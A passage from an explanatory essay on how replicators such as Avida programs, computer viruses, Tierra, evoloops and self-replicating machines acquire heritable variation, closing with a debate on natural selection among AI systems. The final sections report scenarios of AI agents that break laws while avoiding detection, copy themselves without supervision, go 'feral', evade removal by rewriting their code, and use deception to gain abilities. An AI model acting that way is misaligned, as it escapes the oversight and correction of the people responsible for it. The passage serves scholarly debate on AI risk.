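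Avida's designers chose a language that tolerates errors. *Darwin Inside the Machines* (Iliopoulos, Ször and Adami, 2011) estimates that in systems like this, several per cent to tens of per cent of mutations leave a working program. The experimenters also choose the mutation rate. One changed instruction in ten divisions is about a hundred times the rate of the unchecked copier in the worked case. If the rate were zero, the 22 exact copiers would keep making identical programs forever, so Avida's settings can make premise 3 false.

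A program in Avida also has to do less to reproduce than a physical replicator. It has to set aside memory, copy its instructions and divide. As in Tierra, the system supplies the program's interpreter, so mutations can't damage it. In a machine that builds its own interpreter, an error in the interpreter could affect everything else the machine builds.

LaBar and colleagues describe an extreme case, a replicator that could multiply but never adapt because every possible mutation is lethal. They suggest that rivals able to benefit from mutations might eventually outcompete it, which could explain why life on Earth is so evolvable. A machine this brittle would not face that threat if it had its territory to itself, and its own copying errors could not produce a rival.

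### Computer viruses

Computer viruses, programs that copy themselves into other programs or documents, are in one way a better test than Avida, because their authors mostly wrote them to spread and not to evolve, and the copying errors happened on ordinary computers. Many viruses change their appearance from copy to copy to avoid detection, but their authors designed them to do this, and what the virus does stays the same. The question here is whether accidental errors ever produced new viruses that worked.

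Chess reports in *Mushy Mutating Macros* that machine-code viruses hardly ever change by accident outside the laboratory, and that when they do, they almost always stop spreading. They are small and compact, so nearly every byte matters. Iliopoulos and colleagues report that x86, the machine code of most personal computers, tolerates mutations in only a fraction of a per cent of the code, far below the 30% in *Software Mutational Robustness*. This is perhaps partly because the latter study rearranged whole statements or instructions, while a flipped bit can turn an instruction into something quite different.

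Some miscopied viruses still worked. The Frodo virus had a bug that occasionally corrupted part of its own code, but the damage fell in a routine that rarely ran, so the virus kept spreading. Iliopoulos and colleagues also describe a variant of the CIH virus that arose when a random error changed a nonessential piece of code. The altered virus could still replicate, and most virus scanners missed it. This heritable change gave the virus an obvious advantage, but the researchers don't report how far the variant spread.

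Macro viruses changed by accident much more often. They were written in the scripting languages of programs such as Microsoft Word and spread through documents. Bontchev's *Macro Virus Identification Problems* gives three reasons why they survived damage. Word interpreted the code as it ran, so a corrupted line did no harm unless Word reached it. Many viruses set Word to skip any line that caused an error. Virus writers also tended to paste the same copying code into several macros (short named scripts), which Bontchev attributes more to laziness than to foresight. If one macro failed, another could still spread the virus.

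More than 70 variants of the NPAD virus existed, and Chess attributes virtually all of them to simple corruption. About half of NPAD's 100 lines rarely ran, so many errors could be harmless. Iliopoulos and colleagues mention an error in Word that produced thousands of macro virus variants. Such counts can overstate the variety. *Introduction to Macro Viruses* puts the total in May 1997 at many hundreds, or above 1,800 if every single-bit difference counts as a variant.

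Viruses could also lose or exchange whole macros:

- The Rapi virus had a bug that left out some of its macros when it copied itself in a certain way. Bontchev describes how it shrank in two steps to a smaller set that copied itself reliably. This resembles the Avida programs whose own code made them miscopy.
- The Dzt virus had two macros. Some anti-virus programs mistook it for another virus and removed only one of them, and the other went on spreading by itself.
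- Word copied macros by name, so a virus could pick up an unrelated macro that had the right name. Muttik (1999), in *Macro Viruses*, calls this "mating" when the macro came from another virus. Some viruses even carried a macro that Microsoft had released to fight the Concept virus.

Worms, which spread through networks without a host file, could gain code in a similar way. Iliopoulos and colleagues mention a virus called Pinfi that infected worms and travelled with them, and the combination could help both escape detection.

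All these viruses ran on similar computers, but errors were usually fatal in machine code and often harmless in macros. The difference came mainly from how people had written the instructions, which supports the Foresight Institute comment. It also shows that engineers can unintentionally produce replicators that vary and still work.

No one has reported accidental variation leading to cumulative adaptation. Most of the known changes damaged something unimportant, dropped a macro or borrowed one that a person had written. Chess thought that crude natural selection was possible. For example, if a virus displayed a silly message every March, users would notice and remove it, so a copy that had lost the message by accident would do better. But he expected deliberately written viruses to matter much more. Iliopoulos and colleagues reported that the computer scientist Eugene Spafford, who reviewed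 computer viruses as a possible form of artificial life, found no evolution of new functions. They added that self-evolving malicious software had yet to appear.

Macro viruses also had little time. The first one to circulate widely appeared in the summer of 1995, and by early 1997 Microsoft had released Word 97, which could not run the old macro language. Word 97 automatically translated old macros, which created new viruses that nobody had written. Bontchev reports in *The "Pros" and "Cons" of WordBasic Virus Upconversion* that only five of these translated viruses were reliably in circulation by June 1998. He suggests that few organisations had upgraded and that Word 97's built-in protection stopped many of the common viruses from being translated.

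## Changes that are passed on although the instructions are copied exactly

Checksums and encryption protect a machine's instructions, but an offspring also depends on the tools that build it. If those tools have a fault, the offspring's tools may have the same fault, even though every digit of the tape is correct. Programs have no such tools, but they too can produce altered offspring without any random error.

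### Faults that build themselves

A self-replicating machine could pass on a defect that isn't in its instructions if the defective part helps build the same part in its offspring. A dredger with a bent scoop has offspring with straight scoops, because scoops play no part in building scoops, but arms do help build arms. Freitas and Merkle quote a warning from Chris Phoenix, a nanotechnology researcher, that a construction error in a robot arm might make the arms it builds more likely to have the same error, "even with an unchanged blueprint". They also quote Yudkowsky, who imagines a defect in a lever arm that doesn't break the arm but reliably reappears in any lever arm it helps to make.

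Yudkowsky compares such faults to prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold in the same way. Sayama and Nehaniv (2024) explain in *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata* that the healthy and harmful forms have the same sequence of amino acids. The harmful shape can therefore spread without any change in the gene. They regard prions as only a borderline case of self-replication. A faulty arm is a clearer case of inheritance, because it belongs to a machine that builds complete offspring.

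Suppose a dredger measures each new arm against its own. If a stone chips a millimetre off the parent's arm, the arms of its offspring and all later descendants will also be a millimetre short, even though the tape still specifies the full length.

Many faults would not last like this. Suppose a fault of size *x* in the parent's arm causes a fault of size *ax* in the offspring's arm. After ten generations, less than a thousandth of the fault remains if *a* is 0.5. If *a* is 1.1, the fault grows to 2.6 times its original size in that time, and eventually the arm stops working. The fault stays much the same over many generations only if *a* is very close to 1. Prions avoid this problem because the protein has distinct stable shapes, so the harmful shape does not weaken slightly with each copy. A missing atom in a molecular machine might persist for a similar reason, since an atom cannot be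 partly missing.

A machine that copied itself by examining its own body would pass on far more changes than one that worked from a written description, the method von Neumann preferred. If a dredger of this kind examined itself and had a bent scoop, it would build offspring with bent scoops. Exact copying would not prevent this, because the machine would copy the damage too.

### How much a fault could help

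A lasting fault leads to natural selection only if it affects reproduction, and Yudkowsky expects the effect to be tiny. In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* he imagines a nanomachine that copies itself every 1,000 seconds. Its robot arm leaves one carbon atom off the next arm it builds, and that arm repeats the fault when it builds another. Because each copy needs one fewer atom, the faulty machines copy themselves every 999.99999 seconds.

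In 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours, the normal machines double 100 times, and the population grows by a factor of about 10³⁰. The faulty ones double 100.000001 times, so their numbers grow by an extra factor of 2^0.000001, a gain of about 0.7 parts per million.

Yudkowsky chose this small advantage for his example and did not derive it from a design. The result depends heavily on how much time the fault saves:

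| Copying time of the faulty type | Doublings in 100,000 seconds | Growth relative to the normal type |
|---|---|---|
| 999.99999 seconds | 100.000001 | 1.0000007 times |
| 999 seconds | 100.1 | 1.07 times |
| 990 seconds | 101.0 | 2 times |
| 900 seconds | 111.1 | 2,200 times |

Suppose the last of these faults appears in one machine when there are 1,024. During the 90,000 seconds that remain, the normal machines double 90 times and the faulty ones 100 times, so the faulty type ends up as half the population. With Yudkowsky's fault, the faulty type would still be about one in 1,024.

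A single missing atom probably could not save 10% of the copying time, but other faults might save much more. Suppose a machine uses a gauge to reject parts that are out of tolerance, and uses the same gauge to set the gauge of its offspring. If the gauge becomes slightly too loose, the machine rejects fewer parts and finishes sooner, and its offspring inherit the loose gauge. The time saved would depend on how many good-enough parts the original gauge had been rejecting. The loose gauge might also let through parts that break, which could cancel the advantage.

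Yudkowsky also doubts that prions are a powerful enough form of inheritance to support evolution. Cumulative adaptation would need many different faults that persist, let the machine keep working and can build on one another. If a machine had twenty independent places where such a fault could occur, there would be 2²⁰ possible combinations, or about a million. A population would outnumber them after 21 doublings, so this would be limited heredity. Selection could find the best combination, but only the tape could hold much more heritable variation.

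### Kowald's decaying probes

Kowald proposes that self-replicating space probes from other civilisations have not reached us because their machinery deteriorates from one generation to the next, "without a single bit being changed" in their computers.

He takes the idea from cell biology. Ribosomes build proteins, including the proteins in new ribosomes, so a ribosome that makes mistakes may build ribosomes that make more mistakes. In biologists' models of this process, if accuracy is below a critical threshold, each generation of ribosomes is worse than the last until the cell can no longer make proteins. Above the threshold, where living cells normally operate, the error rate stabilizes.

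For probes, Kowald uses a much simpler model, which he calls a toy:

1. A number *S* describes how well a probe functions. Each generation keeps only a fraction *q* of the previous generation's function, so after *n* generations *S*(*n*) = *q*ⁿ.
2. A probe that functions less well takes longer to build a copy. The time is *T*(*n*) = *k* / (*S*(*n*) − *S*ₘ), where *k* sets the overall speed.
3. When *S* falls below the minimum, *S*ₘ, the probe can't build a copy at all.

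Kowald sets *q* at 0.95, so each generation loses 5% of its function, and *S*ₘ at 0.1. He sets *k* at 425, which makes the first copy take 500 years. The table shows the results of his equations with these values.

| Generation | Functional status | Years to build a copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 500 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 850 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 1,600 |
| 30 | 0.21 | 3,700 |
| 40 | 0.13 | 15,000 |
| 44 | 0.105 | 91,000 |
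| 45 | 0.099 | Never |

He also assumes that stars are five light years apart and that probes travel at 1% of the speed of light. The probes cover the first 100 light years in 29,000 years, but take another 114,000 years to cover the next 100. They never get beyond 225 light years, a distance that probes without this problem would cover in 45,000 years.

The model predicts decay rather than adaptation because it has no variation for selection to act on. All probes of the same generation function equally well, so the selection term in the Price equation is zero. The transmission term is negative because every offspring is 5% worse than its parent.

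Selection could act if lines differed in accuracy and offspring inherited the difference. A line with a *q* of 0.99 would last 230 generations and travel 1,150 light years, so any probe found 500 light years from home would belong to one of the more accurate lines. But that line would also be decaying. Adaptation would require some offspring to function better than their parents, and this cannot happen in the model.

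It also rules out the stable outcome that cells achieve, because any *q* below 1 eventually leads to breakdown. Kowald accepts that engineers could build a probe that doesn't break down, but thinks they would have no reason to. Quality checks take time and need extra equipment, and builders with limited lives and budgets would care little about probes that arrive many thousands of years later, so they would choose a faster, less accurate design. This may be true of many builders, but it explains why no probe has arrived only if it is true of all of them. A civilisation that wanted to explore the galaxy, or just took pride in its engineering, would be an exception.

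The short arm example shows roughly how a stable probe would work. If each generation inherits *a* times its parent's error and adds a new error *b*, the total settles at *b*/(1 − *a*) when *a* is less than 1 and grows without limit when *a* is 1 or more. When *a* is 0.5, for example, the error never exceeds twice what a single generation adds.

Engineers can reduce *a* by having the machine measure new parts against something that its parent did not make. If a dredger compares each new arm with its own, *a* is 1. If the tape gives the arm's length as a number of wavelengths of a particular kind of light, a short-armed parent can still build an arm of the right length, as long as its tools can make the correction. The spacing of atoms in a crystal could also serve as the standard. A metal ruler that each parent copies for its offspring would not work, because copying errors would build up.

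Tools can also make parts that are more accurate than the tools themselves. Machinists have long made very flat plates by rubbing three rough ones together in pairs, because all three can fit one another in every position only if they are flat. Kowald's assumption that every copy must be worse than its parent therefore does not hold for all manufacturing.

### Programs that alter their own copies

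Software does not wear out, and ordinary computers carry out almost every instruction correctly. But a program can follow its instructions perfectly and still write something different from itself.

Suppose the dredger's controller has a rule that every tenth tape gets the opposite last digit. Of every ten offspring, a dredger with 010 then has nine with 010, which gives a shallow scoop, and one with 011, which gives a deep scoop. The deep-scooped offspring follows the same rule, so nine out of ten of its own offspring have deep scoops. The pond now has heritable variation, and the machines will keep producing more of it. No part has failed, and anyone who knew the rule could predict every change.

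A rule that altered every tape would have a different effect. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) describe some self-copying programs in *BFF* that reverse themselves each time they copy. Each offspring is a mirror image of its parent, so the original order returns after two generations and the lineage only alternates between two forms.

Programmers can include a rule like the dredger's on purpose, but one can also appear by accident, as in the Avida programs whose own code made them miscopy. In both cases the offspring's tape differs from the parent's. A machine that compared the tape with the original checksum would reject it, but one that checked only whether the copier had followed its instructions would not.

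### Tierra without mutation

The biologist Thomas Ray created Tierra, the virtual world in which each program contains its own copying loop. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), he describes starting it with a single program of 80 instructions, in a memory with room for 60,000. To make the programs vary, he had the system flip bits at random, both in memory and during copying. The system also occasionally carried out instructions slightly wrongly, for example adding two instead of one.

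In one of Ray's examples, a small random error causes a larger change that is not random. Tierra's original program finds its own beginning and end by searching for marker patterns. If one particular bit flips, the marker for its copying loop becomes identical to the marker for its end. The program then measures its length as 45 instructions instead of 80, and copies only those 45, exactly. The offspring has no copying loop, but it can run a neighbour's, so it lives as a parasite.

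Ray writes that a run with no mutations at the outset would not evolve. But he found that a sufficiently complex community kept evolving without bit flips or faulty instructions. Parasites, which are sloppy replicators, moved pieces of code from one program to another and so rearranged the programs on a large scale.

He had not worked out exactly how this happened, but he suspected that parasites could not distinguish the code of living programs from that of dead or half-built ones. Tierra leaves a dead program's code in memory until something overwrites it. For instance, a parasite might be using a neighbour's copying loop when the neighbour dies and another program takes over its space.

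Random errors still affected the speed of evolution. In *Digital Evolution as a Complex System* (1994), Ray reports that programs shrank fastest when a mutation affected about one in four individuals per generation. They shrank more slowly at lower rates, and at higher rates the community sometimes died out. But once parasites had appeared in such a world, a designer could not count on perfect copying to stop evolution.

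### Loops that evolve without chance

Tierra runs had random errors at least at the beginning, whereas Hiroki Sayama's evoloops never have any. Evoloops exist in a cellular automaton, a grid of cells in which a fixed rule determines each cell's next state from its current state and those of its neighbours.

The design goes back to a self-replicating loop published in 1984 by Christopher Langton, the founder of artificial life as a research field. Langton's loop makes exact copies of itself and does not evolve. Sayama and Nehaniv explain that the remains of inactive loops also clogged the grid, leaving no room for new generations. Sayama (1998) credits the evolution of his own loops to three design changes that allowed individuals to die, interact, and keep working after being altered.

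Each evoloop carries its instructions as a chain of signals that circulates inside it. Salzberg, Antony and Sayama (2004), in *Complex Genetic Evolution of Self-Replicating Loops*, label the signals G, T and C. A G makes the loop's arm grow straight ahead, a pair of Ts makes it turn left, and a C only fills space. After three turns, the arm meets its own base, closes into a new loop and separates from the parent.

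When loops are crowded, they collide as they replicate, and a collision can change the signals that the offspring receives. If the altered loop can still replicate, its offspring inherit the change. In *A new structurally dissolvable self-reproducing loop evolving in a simple cellular automata space* (1999), Sayama reports that smaller loops spread because they replicated faster, until the smallest ones dominated. He points out that changes in the loops' bodies caused the changes in their genes.

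Salzberg and colleagues found that the loops kept evolving after reaching their minimum size. The smallest loops come in 15 varieties that can replicate. In one run, varieties replaced one another although they all took about the same time to replicate. The later ones formed denser colonies and did better against competitors. Larger loops have far more varieties, with over two billion at size 18.

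The team then started a population with a sequence that collisions could not remove from any descendant able to replicate. Those descendants therefore could not shrink below size 15, which reduced the advantage of being small. One type after another became dominant over more than six million steps, before the population died out by accident. The run produced 7,106 types, but only 58 could replicate themselves.

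Sayama and Nehaniv note that the same starting pattern always leads to the same history. Natural selection therefore does not require chance. It does require copies to differ from the original, but two identical loops can have different offspring because they have different neighbours.

The grid follows its rule without error, but collisions change the chain of signals, so the loops that evolve don't inherit exactly the same instructions. Von Neumann's own machine, also designed for a grid, has no such source of variation. According to Sayama and Nehaniv, researchers altered its tape by hand in 2011. Some changes prevented reproduction, some were harmless and inherited, and some led to more complex descendants, but people had to make them all.

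### Soups of random programs

Sayama and Ray began with a working replicator, but in *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues started with random programs to see whether replicators would appear. Most of their experiments used about 131,000 programs of 64 bytes each, in a very simple language that lets programs overwrite themselves and each other. In each round, the system joined programs in pairs, ran each pair as a single program and then separated the halves.

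With a small amount of random mutation, self-copying programs took over in about 40% of 1,000 runs within 16,000 rounds. The team then removed the mutations and fixed the sequence of pairings in advance, so that no new randomness entered after the start. To their surprise, self-copying programs took over in about half of the runs.

The replicators were probably not there at the start. Only three of 1,000 runs had a takeover within the first 128 rounds, compared with 22% of runs when the team added one hand-written replicator at the start. In most cases the programs apparently had to rewrite one another for some time before one could copy itself.

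Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that the replicators arose mainly from interaction and self-modification. Knierim and colleagues, several of them from the same team, later qualified this. The earlier study could detect replicators only after they had taken over, so Knierim and colleagues tested programs directly. In ordinary runs, they tested an average of five million programs before the first replicator appeared. With completely random programs, it took 29 million. But when they generated random programs with a better mixture of instructions, it took as few as 94,000.

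Interaction is therefore not an especially good way to find replicators in this language. But a takeover requires interaction, because programs that never interact can't copy themselves over others. The later study confirms that replicators can appear through interaction alone, so the result without mutation still holds.

That result concerns the origin of replicators and their first spread. The spread is natural selection, since programs that copy themselves displace programs that don't, but the experiment did not measure how much adaptation followed without mutation. Interaction also does not produce replicators in every language. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues never saw any arise in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, although hand-written ones often took over. The shortest replicator they could write in it was 60 bytes long. They also tried a variant in which 25 bytes were enough,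 but no replicators arose there either.

### Evolved and built-in copying

In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of copying. They divided 524,288 random programs among 32 grids and gave the programs in each grid a different polynomial to calculate. Programs that calculated it correctly had more chances to interact. In every round, each program had a 1 in 64 chance that one of its 32 bytes would be replaced at random.

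In the first version, programs had to evolve their own method of copying. The first successful replicators used all 32 bytes to copy themselves, which left no room for calculation. A more compact type later took over. It needed only a few bytes for copying and was more likely to keep working after a mutation.

In the second version, the system itself overwrote one program with an exact copy of another, so random mutation was the only source of heritable change. These populations solved more of the harder problems. The programs could use all their space for calculation, and their offspring reliably inherited any progress.

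Cicala and colleagues also traced the ancestry of successful programs. Programs that solved a given problem usually had ancestors from one particular other grid when copying was built in, but from a wider range of grids when copying evolved, at every mutation rate tested. Populations seem to reach the same solutions by more varied routes when the method of copying can change.

Exact copying did not stop these populations from evolving, because mutations came from another source. Without them, selection in the built-in version could only have acted on the programs it started with. In the evolved version, interactions between programs might still have produced new ones, as they did in the earlier soups.

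### What has to stay the same

To stop producing new heritable variants, a population must keep everything that descendants can inherit unchanged. The tape must therefore be unchanged when the next copier reads it. A neighbour may have overwritten part of it since the last check, or the machine's own program may have changed it. A machine in such an environment would have to check its tape against the original checksum before each use as well as after each copy, or prevent other machines from writing on it.

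Most of the body doesn't have to be exact. The features that matter are those that affect the same feature in the offspring, such as the length of an arm that serves as the ruler for the next arm. (Machines that deliberately redesign their offspring need separate treatment, since they may change the tape and the body together.)

Once the tape is well protected, these features may become the main source of variation. In the worked example, a 256-bit hash with a checker that never fails lets through practically no altered tapes in a hundred doublings. But if one offspring in 10²⁰ acquired a lasting assembly fault, the same population would contain about 10¹⁰ such faults. Most would probably slow the machines down or make no difference, but a longer hash would not prevent any of them.

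Engineers could look for these faults by damaging a machine on purpose and measuring its descendants. If a parent's arm is a millimetre short but its great-grandchildren's arms are the right length, that fault does not last. The test would have to cover each part that helps to build others, and it would find only the kinds of damage that the engineers had thought to try.

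## Whether AI systems meet the conditions for natural selection

An AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights, together with ordinary software that runs it. Anyone who has the file can copy it exactly and check the copy with a hash. If a model has 10¹² weights of 16 bits each, the copier from the worked case, which gets one bit in 10¹⁵ wrong, would alter about one copy in 60, and a 256-bit hash would catch practically all of the altered copies. Copying errors are therefore a negligible source of variation among AI models, however many copies people make.

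Models differ a great deal even when they are copied without error, because people and other models keep changing them. Developers train new versions, fine-tune existing ones (train them further for a narrower purpose), and merge the weights of several models into one. Models also help design their successors. An AI agent, a model that acts through software tools, can save notes that affect how it behaves later. Later copies can inherit any of these changes.

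### The conditions one by one

People do most of the copying. A company's software loads a model onto more servers when demand rises, and hobbyists download models whose developers have published the weights. This counts as multiplication in Marletto's wide sense, which allows the copier to be outside the replicator. In this respect, a model is more like a strand of DNA than like von Neumann's machine. The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels point out in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that current AI systems have also copied themselves without human help in tests.

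Heredity depends on how much of a system the copy includes. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) lists prompts, memories, tools, program code and adapters (small files of extra weights) as things besides the original weights that can persist and pass to later copies. Two agents with identical weights can therefore have different heritable traits after a week of different work, which is the kind of variation Metzger had in mind.

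A single heritable change can be large, and it can come from an unrelated lineage. Bacteria pick up genes for antibiotic resistance from other kinds of bacteria, and Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes a possible counterpart in AI. A language model might predict which abilities it needs to replicate and survive, then find code that supplies them instead of waiting for a chance mutation.

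Models differ in how many copies people run, since companies give popular models more servers and retire others. But fitness could also mean the number of later models that descend from a given one, and the two counts can differ. A chatbot with a million running copies may have no successors, while a model that was never released may be the starting point for all its developer's later models.

Generation length varies just as much. Training a leading model takes weeks or months, but an agent can rewrite a prompt in seconds. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety imagines AI systems that modify their own code hundreds or thousands of times an hour. At a thousand times an hour, about 700 million generations would pass in an 80-year human lifetime.

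AI systems can therefore meet all the conditions, at least loosely, even though every file is copied perfectly. They differ from wild organisms mainly in who makes the choices. Harris notes that AI systems already play a substantial part in designing the next generation, but people control the computers and so decide which designs to run. Rana and Singh want regulators to check each deployment for a complete evolutionary loop. Regulators would ask, among other things, whether the system can start new copies by itself, whether its changes last, what selects among the variants, and whether it can reach resources such as cloud computers or robots.

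### Competition and selfish traits

Hendrycks argued in 2023 that such a process would turn out badly for people. He reasoned that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour, so the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his argument, counts a trait as selfish if it expands AI systems' influence at the expense of humans, even if the system has no selfish motive. An AI that helps people build more intelligent but less interpretable systems would count as selfish, because people would have less control over those systems.

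Hendrycks tells a hypothetical story to show how selfish traits could spread without anyone wanting them:

1. Companies give their agents open-ended goals and rules to follow. Most tell an agent not to break the law, but some tell it only not to get caught.
2. The agent with the weaker rule has more options, so it generally gets better results.
3. Other companies copy the more successful agent. They also cut back on human checks, which cost money and seldom find anything wrong.
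4. Agents eventually run the projects that develop new agents, so their traits affect the next generation.

Some developers might build altruistic AI systems, but Hendrycks expects less altruistic ones to outcompete them.

None of these steps requires a copying error. The variation comes from companies' different instructions and from deliberate redesign, so checksums would not stop the process. But the second step depends on how often rule-breaking agents get caught and what happens to them. If breaking the law brings an agent 2% more business, and 2% of such agents get caught and shut down, the two effects almost cancel (1.02 × 0.98 = 0.9996). If detection were better, the law-abiding agent would be fitter. Laws and customers therefore help determine which agents competition favors for copying.

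### Selection by breeders

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich develop this objection in *The Selfish Machine?*, a reply to Hendrycks. They accept that AI systems may satisfy Lewontin's conditions but think these conditions cover too many different processes to support a prediction of selfishness. They prefer Godfrey-Smith's scheme, which treats populations as more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. In the standard biological case, copying is accurate with some mutations, changes are small, and offspring inherit from a few parents. They consider most computer viruses marginal cases because the viruses reproduce at different rates but have no source of new variation.

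AI development departs from the standard case in several ways. Developers make large changes on purpose, and they borrow ideas from one another, which tangles the lines of descent. Boudry and Friederich give most weight to the fact that intelligent agents choose which systems to keep, which they compare to domestication. Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, and the results then depend on what the breeders want. Breeders have made many kinds of dog meek and obedient, partly by killing aggressive animals or preventing them from breeding. This intense selection has made the dogs less selfish.

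Dog breeding counts as natural selection under the definition used here, because heritable differences affect reproduction even when people choose which dogs breed. Boudry and Friederich consider this a question of terminology. They object that Hendrycks uses the broad definition to show that AI systems will undergo natural selection, then relies on what happens in wild populations to predict that these systems will become selfish. This criticism seems right, but it does not refute his story about companies, because commercial pressure may lead companies, like breeders, to select for traits that other people do not want.

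Boudry and Friederich therefore look at how other dangerous technologies developed under competition. Flying became much safer while airlines competed for customers, and nuclear power also became safer. Passengers avoid airlines that seem dangerous, regulators set standards, and accidents are expensive. Pan Am went bankrupt partly because of legal settlements over the 1988 Lockerbie bombing. These cases show that competition does not always erode safety. They may be a poor guide to AI, as Boudry and Friederich partly concede, because a nuclear reactor can fail in a limited number of well-understood ways, while a general-purpose AI system can cause harm in many ways its developers have not foreseen.

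AI systems are also opaque, even to their builders. Boudry and Friederich reply that breeders worked for thousands of years without knowing what a gene was. They admit that this sometimes went wrong, as when a new variety of potato turned out to be poisonous. Breeders can select deliberately without understanding the mechanism, but they are then more likely to get traits that nobody chose.

A harder case is an AI system that understands which traits its breeders want and pretends to have them. Boudry and Friederich answer that a system with a reason to hide its selfishness must already be selfish, so the pretence cannot explain how selfishness arose. They add that the process would be Darwinian only if deception built up gradually over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it, and they know of no good reason to expect that.

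They do agree with Hendrycks about AI systems that escape human control. A domesticated animal "goes feral" when it regains control of its own reproduction, and AI systems would do the same if they copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing time and money. They think the evolution of AI would be fully Darwinian only then. They add that feral systems would also need a source of variation, a condition people often forget.

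Feral systems that did vary might not evolve blindly either. Boudry and Friederich suggest that intelligent ones would plan their own descendants, much as Kershenbaum's probe plans its daughters, and they see no reason to expect such planning to favour selfishness. But if nobody controlled all the systems, selection could still act on the systems' different plans, as it could on the probes' designs.

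"Domesticated" AI systems can also be dangerous. Boudry and Friederich point out that an army could breed AI systems to be as lethal as possible while keeping complete control of their reproduction, just as some breeders have wanted vicious dogs.

### The exchange in PNAS

In 2026 Müller, Steels and Szathmáry brought the dispute to a wider scientific audience with a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Szathmáry is the biologist who distinguished limited from unlimited heredity. According to the abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, AI is evolvable if its components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. In what they call a breeder scenario, people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment that nobody controls. Tierra is a small example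 of an ecosystem scenario, since no one programmed its parasites to use their neighbours' copying loops.

In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry reports the view that the debate about AI risk pays too much attention to the point at which machines match human intelligence, and agrees that this threshold is somewhat arbitrary. Viruses cause a great deal of harm without any intelligence, so evolvable AI might be dangerous long before it was clever. It might also evolve fast because, according to a press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, it could inherit acquired traits and improve by design, whereas organisms have to wait for useful mutations.

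Müller and colleagues also gave reasons to doubt that domestication would keep AI safe, and Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* answers them at length. One reason is that developers select AI for cognitive ability, the trait that lets people control other species, whereas farmers breed sugar beet for sugar, which does not make the plant harder to control. Boudry replies, correctly, that chess programs have far surpassed the best human players without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves, so it is weak evidence about agents that can write software and use the internet.

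Another reason is that control over AI is decentralised. When a developer publishes a model's weights, thousands of users can modify and copy it, and Müller and colleagues think this looks more like ecology than farming. Boudry instead compares these users to medieval farmers and dog owners, who produced countless local breeds because they wanted different things. Such differences make it less likely that one dangerous type would emerge everywhere. This is a fair answer for traits on which tastes differ, but it works less well for a trait that helps a model get chosen under almost any taste, such as persuasiveness.

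They also disagreed about the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Müller and colleagues offered as evidence that AI development is moving closer to the ecosystem scenario. The system keeps an archive of coding agents. In each round it picks one, has a language model write a modified version, and tests the new agent on programming tasks. Agents that do well can become parents, and because the agents write code themselves, an improvement may help with later improvements. Boudry points out that people chose the tests and therefore still control which agents reproduce, which is the usual criterion for domestication.

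If some AI systems did go feral, Müller and colleagues expect attempts to remove them to make matters worse, just as antibiotics promote resistant bacteria. Boudry agrees that stamping them out would be hard, but foresees an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a final catastrophe. The comparison with antibiotics holds only if the targets vary. A drug can select for resistant bacteria only if some bacteria are more resistant than others, and a removal tool that worked on one exact copy of a program would work on every other copy in the same circumstances. An escaped agent that could rewrite its own code could produce the necessary variation.

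PNAS published a short version of Boudry's objections in July 2026, together with a reply. He accepted that uncontrolled evolution among AI systems would be a grave threat but argued that Müller and colleagues had overstated how close it was. He particularly disliked their suggestion that AI might be approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment", because the virus that caused COVID-19 came from a lineage that had undergone selection in wild animals for a very long time, whereas AI systems have been domesticated from the start.

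Müller and colleagues answered that he had misread the comparison. They had meant that, before the pandemic, people already knew how new animal diseases reach humans and could have regulated the risks more strictly. They also appealed to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious harm. More specifically, they argued that as AI systems become more complex, breeders will have to judge them by their behaviour, and behavioural tests can easily miss rare but catastrophic failures. They added that a system able to deceive people could use deception to gain other abilities, including the ability to replicate with heritable variation.

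The argument about testing deserves more weight than the appeal to precaution because it shows how breeding can fail even while the breeders remain in charge. If a dangerous behaviour appears once in a million uses, a test of 10,000 uses has about a 1% chance of revealing it, but it would appear about a thousand times in a billion uses.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responded that precaution also has drawbacks, citing opposition to nuclear power and to genetically modified crops. He repeated that breeders have always judged by outward traits. On deception, he argued that a moth with false markings on its wings differs from a language model because the moth's genes become more common when the trick works. He wrote that a deployed model's future propagation does not depend at all on whether it deceives anyone. That claim is too strong, because developers use people's ratings to train models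 and to decide which versions to keep, so a model that wins undeserved approval may well have more successors. Both sides agree that nobody should release self-replicating AI agents into the wild.

### Harris's tree of programs

Harris's April 2026 model of AI systems that design their successors allows more exact study of this kind of selection. Biological mutations are small, random and roughly reversible, so a population can return to an earlier type. Harris assumes that self-designing programs never return to an earlier design. Their possible descendants form a tree that branches from one original program. The tree is effectively endless, since even the number of programs that would fit in one terabyte has more than two trillion digits.

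The programs determine what their successors look like, while people decide how much computing power each program gets for its descendants. That amount is the program's fitness. If *y*ₙ(*t*) is the quantity of program *n* at time *t*, *f*ₙ is its fitness, and *Q*ₘₙ is the probability that *n* designs *m* as its successor, then

*y*ₘ(*t* + 1) = Σₙ *Q*ₘₙ *f*ₙ *y*ₙ(*t*)

Harris shows that average fitness need not rise even though people give more resources to the fitter programs. Suppose each program designs exactly one successor, and each successor is worse than its parent. Only one kind of program exists at any time, so people have nothing better to choose, and fitness can fall to zero. In the Price equation, the selection term is zero and the transmission term is negative, as with Kowald's decaying probes. Fisher's theorem does not rule out this decline because it assumes that offspring have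 the same fitness as their parents.

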